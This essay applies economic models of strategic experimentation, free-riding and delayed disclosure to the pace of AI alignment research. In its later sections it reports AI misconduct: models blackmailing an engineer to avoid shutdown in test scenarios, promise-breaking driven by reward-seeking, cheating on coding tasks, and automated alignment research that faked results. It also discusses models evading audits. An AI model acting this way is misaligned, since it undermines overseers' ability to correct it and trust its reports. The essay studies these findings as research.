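Several methods that preserve diversity in models, such as slowing down communication, would be hard to use in a real community. Scientists want others to read their work, and open sharing is one of the main norms of academic research. Nobody can be sure in advance that a problem is hard enough for slower sharing to help, and if it isn't, the community only loses time. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman warns that some of the social arrangements that preserve diversity are also particularly likely to polarize a community.

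Journals and research teams can reduce communication in milder ways. Zollman (2009), in *Optimal publishing strategies*, compared ways for journals to select papers and found that diversity lasted best when they published relatively few, chosen at random from those above a quality threshold. Teams can also work apart for a limited time. Four teams of the Event Horizon Telescope each used their own methods to produce an image of a black hole from the same data, and compared the images only afterwards. This separation kept one team's mistakes from influencing the others. It checked a shared result but did not preserve rival theories.

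Stubbornness and mild confirmation bias help in some models, because stubborn researchers keep testing a method after others have given up. But in the same models, too much of either trait leaves the community permanently divided, and nobody can set these traits at the right strength.

Funding is a more practical tool, because it can keep several methods in use while everyone sees all the results. A funder can give most of its money to the leading method and reserve a smaller share for the others. Some bandit algorithms explore in a similar way, except that here different laboratories do the exploring. Few laboratories that depend on specialized equipment can change methods quickly, so those working on less popular methods need long grants. Their researchers also take a greater risk of having nothing to show for their work, so it may be fair to compensate them. If experts disagree about which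 methods are promising, the funder can reject the clearly weak proposals and hold a lottery among the others, with better odds for the favourites.

Doctors may ethically enrol patients in a trial only while there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, so a funder cannot keep a treatment under trial once the evidence against it is strong.

If results are slow, a funder can do the most for diversity before testing begins. Suppose there are ten methods and ten laboratories, and each laboratory can test one method. If the laboratories choose independently and each method is equally likely to be chosen, they will on average test between six and seven methods before the first results arrive. If they all have the same favourite, they will test only one. A funder who assigns each laboratory a different method can have all ten tested from the start.

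## Waiting for other people's results, and racing them

A funder can assign methods to laboratories, but most researchers choose their own, and each may prefer to let somebody else run the trial. Economists call it free-riding when people hold back their own trials to learn from other people's. The scientists in Zollman's model never free-ride, because they look only one round ahead. A researcher who looks further ahead can gain by waiting whenever her colleagues share their results, and the gain depends on how soon she hears them. If only the first success earns a reward, she has another reason to hesitate, because somebody else's pending trial may succeed before hers.

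### Why shared results lead to too few trials

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003; final version 2005) set out what became the standard model of free-riding in research. Several researchers choose at every moment between a safe method, which pays a known amount, and an uncertain one, which is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. The uncertain method pays out at random times if it is good and never if it is bad, so a single payout proves that it is good. Everyone sees everyone else's choices and results immediately, so they all share the same estimate of the probability that the method is good. That estimate falls for as long as people try the method without success.

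*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) later tested this model in an experiment. The safe method gives 10 points per second. A good uncertain method gives 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, or 25 per second on average. The game ends at a random moment, on average 120 seconds away.

Suppose two researchers think the uncertain method has a 20% chance of being good. Trying it for one second brings an expected 5 points, while the safe method brings 10, so the researcher who tries it gives up 5. The chance of a payout in that second is 0.2 × 1/100, or 0.002. After a payout, each researcher can expect an extra 15 points per second for the rest of the game, about 1,800 points in all. One second of trying is therefore worth 3.6 points to the researcher who does it and another 3.6 to her colleague. Their combined gain of 7.2 points is more than the 5 given up, but she alone loses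 the 5 and gains only 3.6, so she uses the safe method.

N researchers who wanted the highest joint payoff would stop when the cost of a trial equals N times its benefit to one of them:

s − g p = N × λ p (g − s) / r

Here s is the safe payoff, g is the average payoff of a good uncertain method, λ is how often it pays out, and r is the discount rate (in the example, the chance per second that the game ends). Solving for p gives the threshold belief. The table shows everyone's total time on the uncertain method, starting from a belief of 0.5 and assuming it never pays out.

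| Researchers | Threshold belief, cooperating | Total time, cooperating | Total time, each for herself | Chance of missing a good method, cooperating | Chance of missing it, each for herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 119 seconds | 119 seconds | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 163 seconds | 119 seconds | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 193 seconds | 119 seconds | 14% | 30% |

(Hoelzemann and Klein print lower thresholds for two and three researchers, 0.10 and 0.05, which do not follow from their own formula.)

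Three selfish researchers together spend no more time trying the uncertain method than one would alone. The last one to try it has no reason to continue longer than she would by herself, and the others know this. Cripps and colleagues found the same total in every equilibrium in which the researchers change roles a limited number of times. An equilibrium is a set of plans that nobody can improve on by changing only her own. If the researchers take turns in ever smaller steps, they can come close to the ideal total, but they still learn too slowly.

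Free-riding slows learning in the other equilibria too. In one, each researcher divides her time between the two methods and spends less of it on the uncertain one as she grows less confident that it works. In others, the researchers take turns. With two researchers, the one who will have to make the last trials alone wants to delay them, so she stops trying the uncertain method for a while beforehand. Her colleague will benefit from those last trials without having to make them, so she is willing to work now to reach that stage sooner. The more evenly they share the work, the longer both keep trying the method at the same time, and the faster they learn.

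This model has only one uncertain method, as do most later models of delay and secrecy that build on it. They show how much researchers experiment and how quickly, but not how varied their methods are. A real researcher who leaves one new method to her colleagues might start on a different new method instead of going back to a safe one, in which case free-riding would increase variety.

### News that comes late or stays private

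If free-riding depends on hearing other people's results, hearing them later might reduce it. Gordon, Marlats and Ménager (2021), in *Observation delays in teams and effort cycles*, studied partners on a project that is complete as soon as one of them succeeds. They know the project can succeed, but not how long it will take. Each partner learns of her own success immediately, but of a partner's only after a fixed delay.

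In equilibrium, the partners alternate between full effort and complete rest. After a spell of work, one of them may already have finished the project, so the others rest until news of it would have reached them. If no news comes, they all start work again. When news takes less time to arrive, the rests are shorter and more frequent.

A small lag makes patient partners work harder on average, so they finish the project sooner on average. They also have the most room to improve, because they do very little when news is immediate. Suppose that success is worth 1 to each of two partners, and that the effort it takes costs 0.2 on average. If each partner discounts the future by 10% over the time that success takes at full effort, each works at 40% of full effort when there is no lag. If either worked harder, the other would do better to wait. With a discount rate of 1%, a partner loses less by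 waiting, and each works at only 4% of full effort.

Results may also stay private permanently. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025), two researchers take turns choosing between a safe method and an uncertain one. Each sees the other's choices but not their results. A researcher who has had a success keeps using the uncertain method, so her colleague takes persistence as a possible sign of success. This gives a researcher who has only failed a reason to continue, because one more trial may keep her colleague hopeful enough to run another, and she can infer its result from what the colleague does next. This would not work if results were public, because her colleague would see the failure.

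Suppose that a trial costs 1, that a good method succeeds in one trial out of ten and then pays 20, and that both researchers discount by 10% per round and start with a belief of 0.5. If results are public, they give up after seven failures between them. The best number for the two together would be ten. Renault and colleagues prove that with private results they never stop sooner than with public ones. In pure equilibria, where nobody chooses at random, they run at least the ideal number of trials and at most twice as many, so here between 10 and 20. (For some starting beliefs, no pure equilibrium of the kind they consider exists.)

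A simple equilibrium shows where the extra trials come from. Each researcher runs seven trials, as many as she would run alone. Because both planned to run that many, neither learns anything from seeing the other continue. In the next round, a researcher who has succeeded carries on and one who has failed stops, which reveals her results. If the method is bad, they have run 14 trials between them, four more than were worth running. Secrecy therefore stops the researchers from holding back, but it also leads them to repeat work that sharing results would have avoided.

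*Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (Knoepfle and Salmi, 2024) studies how a planner should release news that she can delay but not invent. In the model, many people decide whether and when to adopt a new technology, and early users produce evidence that may prove it good or bad. The technology looks worth adopting from the start, but people wait to learn from those who go first. The best policy is to announce bad news immediately and hold back good news until a fixed date.

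The planner treats the two kinds of news differently because they affect different decisions. Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of being good, and that a patient who uses it gets a benefit of 1 if it is good and a harm of 1 if it is bad. A patient who waits a year and hears nothing will use it anyway. If early users have a 30% chance of finding proof either way during that year, there is a 12% chance that bad news will save her from the harm. There is also an 18% chance of good news, but that only lets her start a few months sooner. At a discount rate of 5% a year, prompt bad news is worth about 0.11 to her and prompt good news less than 0.01.

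Holding back good news therefore does little harm to those who wait, and it gives them less reason to wait. It also makes silence reassuring, because any bad news would already be out. More people adopt early, so any proof that the technology is bad turns up sooner. Knoepfle and Salmi show that everyone does better than under full openness, although the policy can produce more early users than would be ideal. They compare it to clinical trials that report harmful side effects at once but publish evidence of benefit only at a planned end date. If people become so pessimistic that they would no longer adopt without good news, the planner has to release good news too.

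### A race with results still pending

In the early 1980s, a doctoral student considering searching for planets around other stars faced two risks, as Klein and colleagues point out. There might be no such planets to find, or another team might be about to find one. By 1992, when Didier Queloz began his doctorate, a decade of failed searches had lowered hopes but also driven away many competitors. Queloz joined Michel Mayor's search, and in 1995 they made the discovery that later won them a Nobel Prize.

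Klein and colleagues model such a race by replacing their single funder with a stream of investors who arrive one after another. Each investor has one chance to put some or all of her money into the uncertain method. As before, results take Δ years and only the first success pays. There is no free-riding in the usual sense, because an investor who passes up her chance cannot come back later to use what she has learned. She does have to worry about everyone who invested during the last Δ years. Her chance of being able to win is

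p × e^(−λK)

where p is her belief that the method works and K is the total that others have invested during those years. The second factor is the chance that none of these pending investments will succeed if the method works. She invests if the product is above the single funder's threshold belief.

In an example from the paper, the lag is one year, a unit of investment costs 0.2, a working method produces successes at a rate of 0.7 per unit, and the discount rate is only 0.1% a year. The threshold belief is 0.286. If the starting belief is 0.4, the first investors put in everything they have. After about 0.48 years, if the method works, there is a 28.5% chance that a pending investment will succeed first. The chance that the method works and no pending investment beats the next investor is therefore 0.4 × 0.715, or 0.286, so she would only break even. Any further investment would lose money,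 so nobody invests for the next half year.

The first results then arrive. If they include no success, investors become less hopeful, but they also have fewer pending trials to fear, and they begin to invest again. In this second spell, they put in 40% of their money at first and 32% by the end. After another pause, a third spell starts at 13% and falls to 10%, and the pattern continues with ever smaller amounts. An investor may therefore stay out during a pause even though she is more optimistic than someone who invests later.

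The pauses take up 52% of the time in this example, and 76% if the lag is two years. With a starting belief of 0.9 and a one-year lag, investors never pause. They put in everything for about 3.7 years and then gradually invest less.

If nothing ever succeeds, the investors spend about 0.73 units in total, the same amount as a funding agency would, because both continue until their belief has fallen to the threshold. But the investors waste money by spending about two thirds of the total before anyone has seen a result. Klein and colleagues show that all later investors only break even. An agency could spend half the money, wait for the results and spend the other half only if nothing had succeeded. This plan has an expected net payoff about 14% higher than the race. The investors cannot follow it, because each has a single chance to invest and takes it if she expects to gain.

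If investors can choose when to invest, they crowd in together. Investment then comes in bursts one lag apart for as long as people remain hopeful enough, and the crowding removes everyone's expected profit. In a version by Klein and colleagues where each extra unit costs more than the last, investment no longer stops completely between bursts, although it can still rise and fall.

The outcome lag discourages investors in this race, whereas a small communication lag encourages patient partners in a team. A partner shares in a colleague's success, so she is tempted to stop and let others do the work, and late news about her partners can weaken that temptation. An investor in the race gets nothing from a rival's success, so every rival's trial with a pending result is a threat to her. A longer lag means more of these trials are pending when she has to decide.

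### Free-riding in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein recruited 100 people from a university in Sydney and put them in groups of two or three to play the game with the safe and the uncertain method. In half the groups, the uncertain method was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so people could learn from each other. In the other half, whether it was good or bad was determined independently for each person, so other people's results were useless. All groups played the same six games, with the same lengths and randomly drawn payouts. The first three rows of the table give shares of the time before anyone could be certain that the uncertain method was good.

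| | Pairs, shared quality | Pairs, independent quality | Threes, shared quality | Threes, independent quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the uncertain method | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| The same, at beliefs where free-riding should occur | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one person trying it | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Average points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The first row alone does not prove free-riding, because people's belief falls faster when they share results, so they should give up sooner anyway. The second row avoids this problem by covering only beliefs between 0.23 and about 0.35, at which a person acting alone should carry on. People who could learn from others still tried the uncertain method much less. They also took turns, as in many of the equilibria that Cripps and colleagues describe, and often left one person to try it alone.

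Some of the gap must have another cause, though. People with shared methods also tried the uncertain method less at the start, when it was so likely to be good that trying it was best whatever the others did. In pairs, they spent 68% of that time on it, compared with 90% when the quality of each person's method was independent. The gap widened significantly in pairs once free-riding became worthwhile, but not in groups of three.

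Despite the free-riding, people scored higher when they could learn from each other, although the difference for pairs was only marginally significant. Sharing results reduced the number of trials, but what people learned from the remaining ones more than made up for it.

In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, Brütt (2025) found much less free-riding among 384 students who worked in pairs. Each student decided how much of a budget to spend on a project in each of two stages, and one success paid €13 to both members of the pair. Some pairs worked on the same project and others on two separate ones. Only some students saw what their partner had spent in the first stage.

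In theory, students working on the same project should spend 34% of the budget in the first stage if their partner can't see their spending and 10% if the partner can. Seeing high spending without success makes the partner more pessimistic, so each student has a reason to spend little when the other is watching. But students spent more when their partners could see their spending. They understood that failures should make them more pessimistic, so confusion about this doesn't explain the result. Brütt thinks that they were trying to set an example and that this created a norm of high spending.

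Theory predicted that students would spend more in the first stage on separate projects, about 50% of the budget, but they spent considerably more when they worked on the same one. Giving researchers different methods may therefore reduce the effort that comes from working together. But in Brütt's experiment the students shared the prize, while in Hoelzemann and Klein's the participants shared only information.

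### Drug trials after a disclosure rule

A change in US regulation provides evidence from real research. From 2017, companies had to publish the results of many more clinical trials on time, including trials of drugs that regulators had not approved. The rule shortened the communication lag but not the outcome lag. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues compared company trials before and after the change. They looked mainly at Phase 2 trials, which give a drug to up to several hundred patients to test whether it works.

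| | Before 2017 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trials with results public within two years | 68% | 78% |
| The same, unsuccessful trials only | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the drug within a year | almost 70% | under 50% |
| Active sites in a cancer trial after two years | about 8 | under 4 |

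The last row covers Phase 2 cancer trials, where a site is a hospital or clinic that enrols and treats patients. Opening more sites costs money but brings results faster, so a drop in the number of sites is a direct sign that companies were investing more slowly.

Rising costs or new technology could also have slowed trials around 2017, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule this out. But Cunningham and colleagues make two better comparisons. First, the share of results made public within two years also rose among universities and other sponsors outside industry, from about 20% to 60%, yet their trials slowed much less than companies' trials, if at all. Second, companies slowed most when many trials of related drugs had finished but their results were not yet public. This pattern appeared only after the rule came in, when companies could expect to see those results soon. Leaving out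 data from after March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted research, did not change the main findings.

Their data also help to separate learning from racing. When more drugs that worked in the same way succeeded in Phase 2, a company became more likely to start a Phase 2 trial of its own drug, and when more of them failed, it became less likely to. For drugs that treated the same kind of disease, rivals' successes made the company less likely to start a trial, and their failures made it more likely to. Companies thus seem to treat rivals' results as evidence about their own drug in the first case and as a sign of how much competition they will face in the second, and waiting for those results is useful in both.

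This is fairly good evidence that companies wait for each other's results when they expect to see them soon, but it does not show that the rule did more harm than good. Some of the trials that companies postponed or kept small may have been pointless, and a rival's failure would have shown this. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model of two firms to show that full disclosure can leave society worse off if patients lose enough from the delay, but they do not estimate whether that happened here.

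## How long alignment methods wait for a verdict

Drug companies know roughly how long a trial will take, but alignment researchers often don't know how long they will wait for a decisive result, because the AI system that would provide it may not exist yet. To apply the bandit and network models to alignment research, we need to know how long results take, how many choices researchers make while they wait, and how much time is left in which a result could still change anything. How long results take depends heavily on which test we have in mind.

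### Tests that take days and tests that need a new system

Some results arrive within hours. Anthropic had its AI model Claude look for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, measured the result on public benchmarks and tried again. In the most realistic version, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early copy of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours, or about one every 70 minutes. The best method closed 65% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

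Other results take months. Developers train models in stages, and Anthropic did not test whether these gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on other tasks. The methods did work on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had used in its search. But a developer can learn how a method performs in the next generation of models only by building that generation and seeing how people use it.

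Results take longest for systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. Developers normally train a model to score well with the people or programs that judge its answers. If the model understands the judges' mistakes, it can learn to give answers that only look right to them. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares such a model to a student whose teacher is less intelligent than she is. It also calls current measures of alignment "relatively surface-level", good enough for chatbots but not for future systems in varied and sometimes high-stakes settings.

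Researchers can run a stand-in for the slow test now. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on judgments made by GPT-2, a much weaker model, to see whether GPT-4 would copy GPT-2's mistakes or do better. They had the correct answers, so they could tell which had happened. The experiment took no longer than any other, but the test it stands in for has to wait for models that are stronger than humans at every kind of task. Quick results may also be a poor guide to slow ones, because a model that optimizes only for its graders' approval behaves just like an aligned one as long as the graders reward the right things.

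### From proposal to later findings

Training on human feedback has the longest record. People compare a model's answers, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed the method in 2017 and tried it on simulated robots and video games. It came into wide use in 2022, when OpenAI applied it to the language models that led to ChatGPT.

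Early results for chatbots were good, and a serious gap came to light only with Claude 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. In tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced Claude's behaviour mainly to its safety training in *Teaching Claude Why*. That training consisted almost entirely of human-feedback data from ordinary chats, which had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models but was not enough once the models could use tools and act on their own. This finding came about eight years after the proposal and three years after wide use began.

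Another year passed before researchers measured a more general problem with training by reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other set swapped these two preferences. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise.

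The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on, and a researcher who tested only the early version would have seen little of it. (The run was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training, so the result concerns reinforcement learning in general more than human feedback in particular.)

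Training on a written constitution came into use faster. Anthropic published the method in December 2022 and used it in the first Claude models a few months later. In this method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and an AI's judgments replace many of the human ones. In 2026, experiments by Kutasov and colleagues showed in detail which kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations.

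The researchers first tried the obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples and did better on a broader assessment. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

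| Method | Proposed | First large use | Later finding | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 2017 | 2022 | Chat data are not enough for models that use tools (2025) | 8 years |
| Written constitution | 2022 | 2023 | Teaching the reasons works better than examples of good behaviour alone (2026) | 3½ years |
| Weak models supervising strong ones | 2023 | – | No test yet with humans as the weaker party on every kind of task | 3 years so far |

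These intervals include more than outcome lags. In 2022, Anthropic used its principles to judge and rewrite answers, whereas in 2026 Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on texts about the constitution, so the late result partly concerns a newer method. Some of the wait came from having to devise a test for a system that was already available. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, fifteen months before Højmark and colleagues published their test of it. More people working on tests could shorten that part of the wait. Publication also took time. Anthropic's new training methods had improved its models since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but the company didn't publish its account of them until the following May.

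The table also understates how long verdicts take, because the slowest ones haven't been reached yet and their final times are unknown.

Alignment differs from the earlier models in a way that matters for the arithmetic. A surgeon who operates a year later learns the five-year result a year later. But an alignment method from 2017 and one from 2025 may both be waiting for the same future system. If that system arrives at time S and a test on it takes m, the decisive result comes at

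S + m

however early researchers began. It is useful only if S + m is earlier than the deadline T, and the number of decisive feedback rounds is roughly (T − S)/m. Suppose the system arrives in July, each test takes a month, and after December nobody can change course. Researchers then get about six rounds. If the deadline is the arrival itself, they get none, even if they spent ten years preparing.

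### Whether there is a second try

Much of a long-running dispute about alignment can be framed as a disagreement over the gap between S and T. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that there is no gap. Scientists usually have as many tries as they need, but a misaligned system powerful enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to make a second attempt. Developers can't train a model on examples of that failure, so they have to develop their methods on weaker systems and then rely on those methods in a stronger one. Yudkowsky expects that many of the worst problems won't appear in weaker systems at all. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, but that people are not on course to solve it in time and on the "first critical try".

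Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues for a similar priority for a different reason. In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for AI, Wentworth argues, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on the cases where it fails. It could fail because AI improves too quickly, or because a flaw stays hidden until it is too late to fix.

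This argument doesn't depend on trial and error being likely to fail. It is weaker in intermediate cases, where trial and error would work if developers had a few more rounds than the schedule allows, because getting results sooner could make time for those rounds.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed training on human feedback, agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. In 2022 he argued that researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, where an AI earns a high score by cheating, in the laboratory and measure clearly whether a remedy works. He was less confident about studying an AI that behaves well only until it can safely pursue other aims. If that turns out to be a real problem, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that researchers could study it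 in the same way.

His other reason is that most plausible methods depend on something researchers can check today. For example, a method may require that people understand what goes on inside a model, or that a model can't tell a test from real use. Researchers can check either requirement on current models. They can also prefer methods that have no particular reason to fail just when AI becomes dangerous.

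Later events partly support both sides. Højmark and colleagues did roughly what Christiano predicted, measuring a feared tendency in a model that was not itself a catastrophic danger. Anthropic caught Claude 4's blackmail in invented scenarios and improved later models. But Anthropic's training had seemed adequate until models began to use tools. People who doubt Christiano's view worry about this kind of abrupt change, because a method can work for several generations of models and then stop working when the next one does something new.

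The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can check it. Much of it resembles biology or physics, where experiments settle most questions sooner or later, and he is fairly optimistic about that part. Some of it is closer to philosophy, where neither experiments nor formal proofs help much. Einstein's theory of relativity was conceptual but wouldn't belong in this second group, because others could test its predictions. A more capable AI system won't necessarily settle the philosophical questions, and their outcome lag may never end.

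A partial check can be better at finding flaws than at ruling them out. Others can usually tell whether a reviewer is right that an alignment plan lacks a particular important idea, but they can't confirm a reviewer's claim that nothing is missing. Even so, Carlsmith thinks developers can probably build AI systems capable of expert-level alignment research without first needing major ideas that nobody can test.

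For systems at about that level, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a plan that assumes several tries. The developer trains a model and audits it with many largely independent methods, such as attempts to provoke bad behaviour and tools for reading its internal workings. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the rough cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. Monitoring continues after release. Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. It found that partly trained versions were cheating on coding tasks and adjusted the training, which partly fixed the problem.

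Even with plenty of time, a developer can safely retrain and re-audit a model only a limited number of times. Each time the developer retrains a model until it passes, the process slightly favours models that can evade the audits. With a full set of good audits, the developer might safely repeat the cycle thousands of times, but with only two or three audits, even a handful of repetitions could be too many. The bandit models don't include this limit, because repeating a test in them doesn't make it less reliable.

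Anthropic also expects the plan's assumptions to start failing for substantially superhuman systems, because people will be less able to supervise them and the systems may find ways past the audits that no human tester thought of. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* hesitantly explores whether careful trial and error could turn a moderately powerful AI into one that reliably accepts correction. It was written by someone who thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail. So there is a reasonable case that T comes after S for systems near the level of human experts, but nobody has comparable evidence for much stronger ones.

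### How much time is left

Forecasts of when such systems will arrive changed sharply during 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts several milestones on the way to fully automated AI research. One is the arrival of an automated coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), made only slight changes.

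Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a good deal. They mean an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the six, gave only a 50% chance that such an AI would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

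They tried several ways of estimating the date:

| Basis of the estimate | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the latest speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's skill at choosing what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI speeds up software research for each gain in ability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
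| Trend in how much AI company staff say that AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The main evidence for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is consistent with the 1.7 times speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI alone.

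The estimate is less firm than the forecasts based on it might suggest. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

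Some people expect a longer wait. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. But their argument is mainly about adoption, and an AI company can use its own systems in its research immediately. Within the AI Futures Project's estimates, the slowest method adds only about half a year to the end of 2027. However, the project revised its dates by more than a year within three months, and it could revise them back.

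The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is not automatically the deadline. Lifland and colleagues fear that it will be close to one, because they think companies are not on track to align such a system and may use it to build its successors anyway. Taking the end of 2027 as one possible deadline and mid-2028 as another, and counting from early December 2026, the number of feedback rounds looks like this:

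| Type of test | Time per round | By end of 2027 | By mid-2028 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search on one existing model | 60 hours | about 155 | about 230 | about 300 |
| Training and releasing a new generation of models | 6 months | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Proposal to a major later finding, as with human feedback | 8 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The six months in the second row is the time between Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column shows what a one-year slowdown would add to the shortest schedule. Automated searches would hardly need the extra year, but developers could learn from twice as many generations.

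Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In 2022, Christiano guessed that worries about safety would delay AI by three to six months if the dangers looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his typical bad scenario. He thought institutions and politics would make a longer delay difficult.

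None of the rounds in the table is a decisive test of the superhuman researcher, because those tests can begin only once it exists. Suppose one audit followed by retraining takes two months. A company that waits six months before relying on the system gets three rounds, and one that relies on it from the first day gets none. The number of decisive rounds therefore depends less on when the system arrives than on how long the company is willing to wait before relying on it.

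### More experiments before the same verdict

Automated research changes both the number of decisions and the deadline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, eleven times as much as before.

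The mix of tasks changed, so part of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. Running time also measures activity rather than useful results, and OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. Even so, a researcher with several agents can start many more experiments in a month than she could alone.

Those extra experiments add to the number of pending results. Suppose a field runs 100 alignment experiments a month and the AI system needed to settle them is 24 months away. When the system arrives, 2,400 experiments will be waiting for a decisive result. If automation allows ten times as many experiments but also doubles the speed of AI progress, the system will arrive in 12 months and 12,000 experiments will be waiting, five times as many.

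For quick tests, the number of rounds researchers get depends on how much faster the tests become and how much sooner the deadline comes. If a test takes a tenth of the time and the deadline comes twice as soon, researchers get five times as many rounds. But if people need a month to read and think about each result, and automation can't shorten that month, cutting the deadline from two years to one reduces the number of rounds from 24 to 12. Some checking of this sort is hard to avoid. When Anthropic reviewed about 1,600 records of its automated alignment research, it found attempts to cheat in 39, such as obtaining the test answers or reporting only the best results. It used another Claude model to find them, and warned that this might not work as well on future models.

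Automation may also help alignment research less than it helps research on making AI more capable. Capability researchers can often measure success directly, such as through benchmark scores or revenue, while some alignment questions require human judgment. Carlsmith thinks it very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate. If so, automation would speed up the arrival of the future systems more than it sped up trustworthy alignment results, and the work that depends on human judgment would lose the most time.

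The balance could improve after the first expert-level systems arrive. Anthropic hopes to use them for safety research, which would add the best work of both people and machines when decisive tests first become possible. This would work only if the systems are aligned well enough not to sabotage the research and developers leave time for it between S and T.

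## When delay makes early diversity in alignment worth more, and when less

Alignment researchers may have time for many rounds of a quick test, one or two rounds of a slower one, and none of the slowest. The value of early diversity differs in each case, so the advice to diversify can be right for some kinds of alignment work but not others.

### Many rounds, or only one or two

If results come long before the deadline, researchers can try methods in turn. In the earlier example with eight methods, testing them all at once gained nothing when a test took nine months and six years remained. Much current alignment work also produces results early enough to do this. Anthropic's automated search takes only days, so a researcher who thinks of another method next month can try it then. It still makes sense to occasionally retest methods that did badly, because a few unlucky results can lead a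 whole community to drop a good one, but this needs only a small share of the effort.

The starting date matters much more when a test needs a new generation of models. Suppose developers need five months to prepare a method for use in training, and another six to train a model with it, release it and see how it behaves. To have the result by the end of 2027, they must begin by the end of January 2027. If the preparation takes eight months, they are already too late, because the work would take fourteen months and only about thirteen remain.

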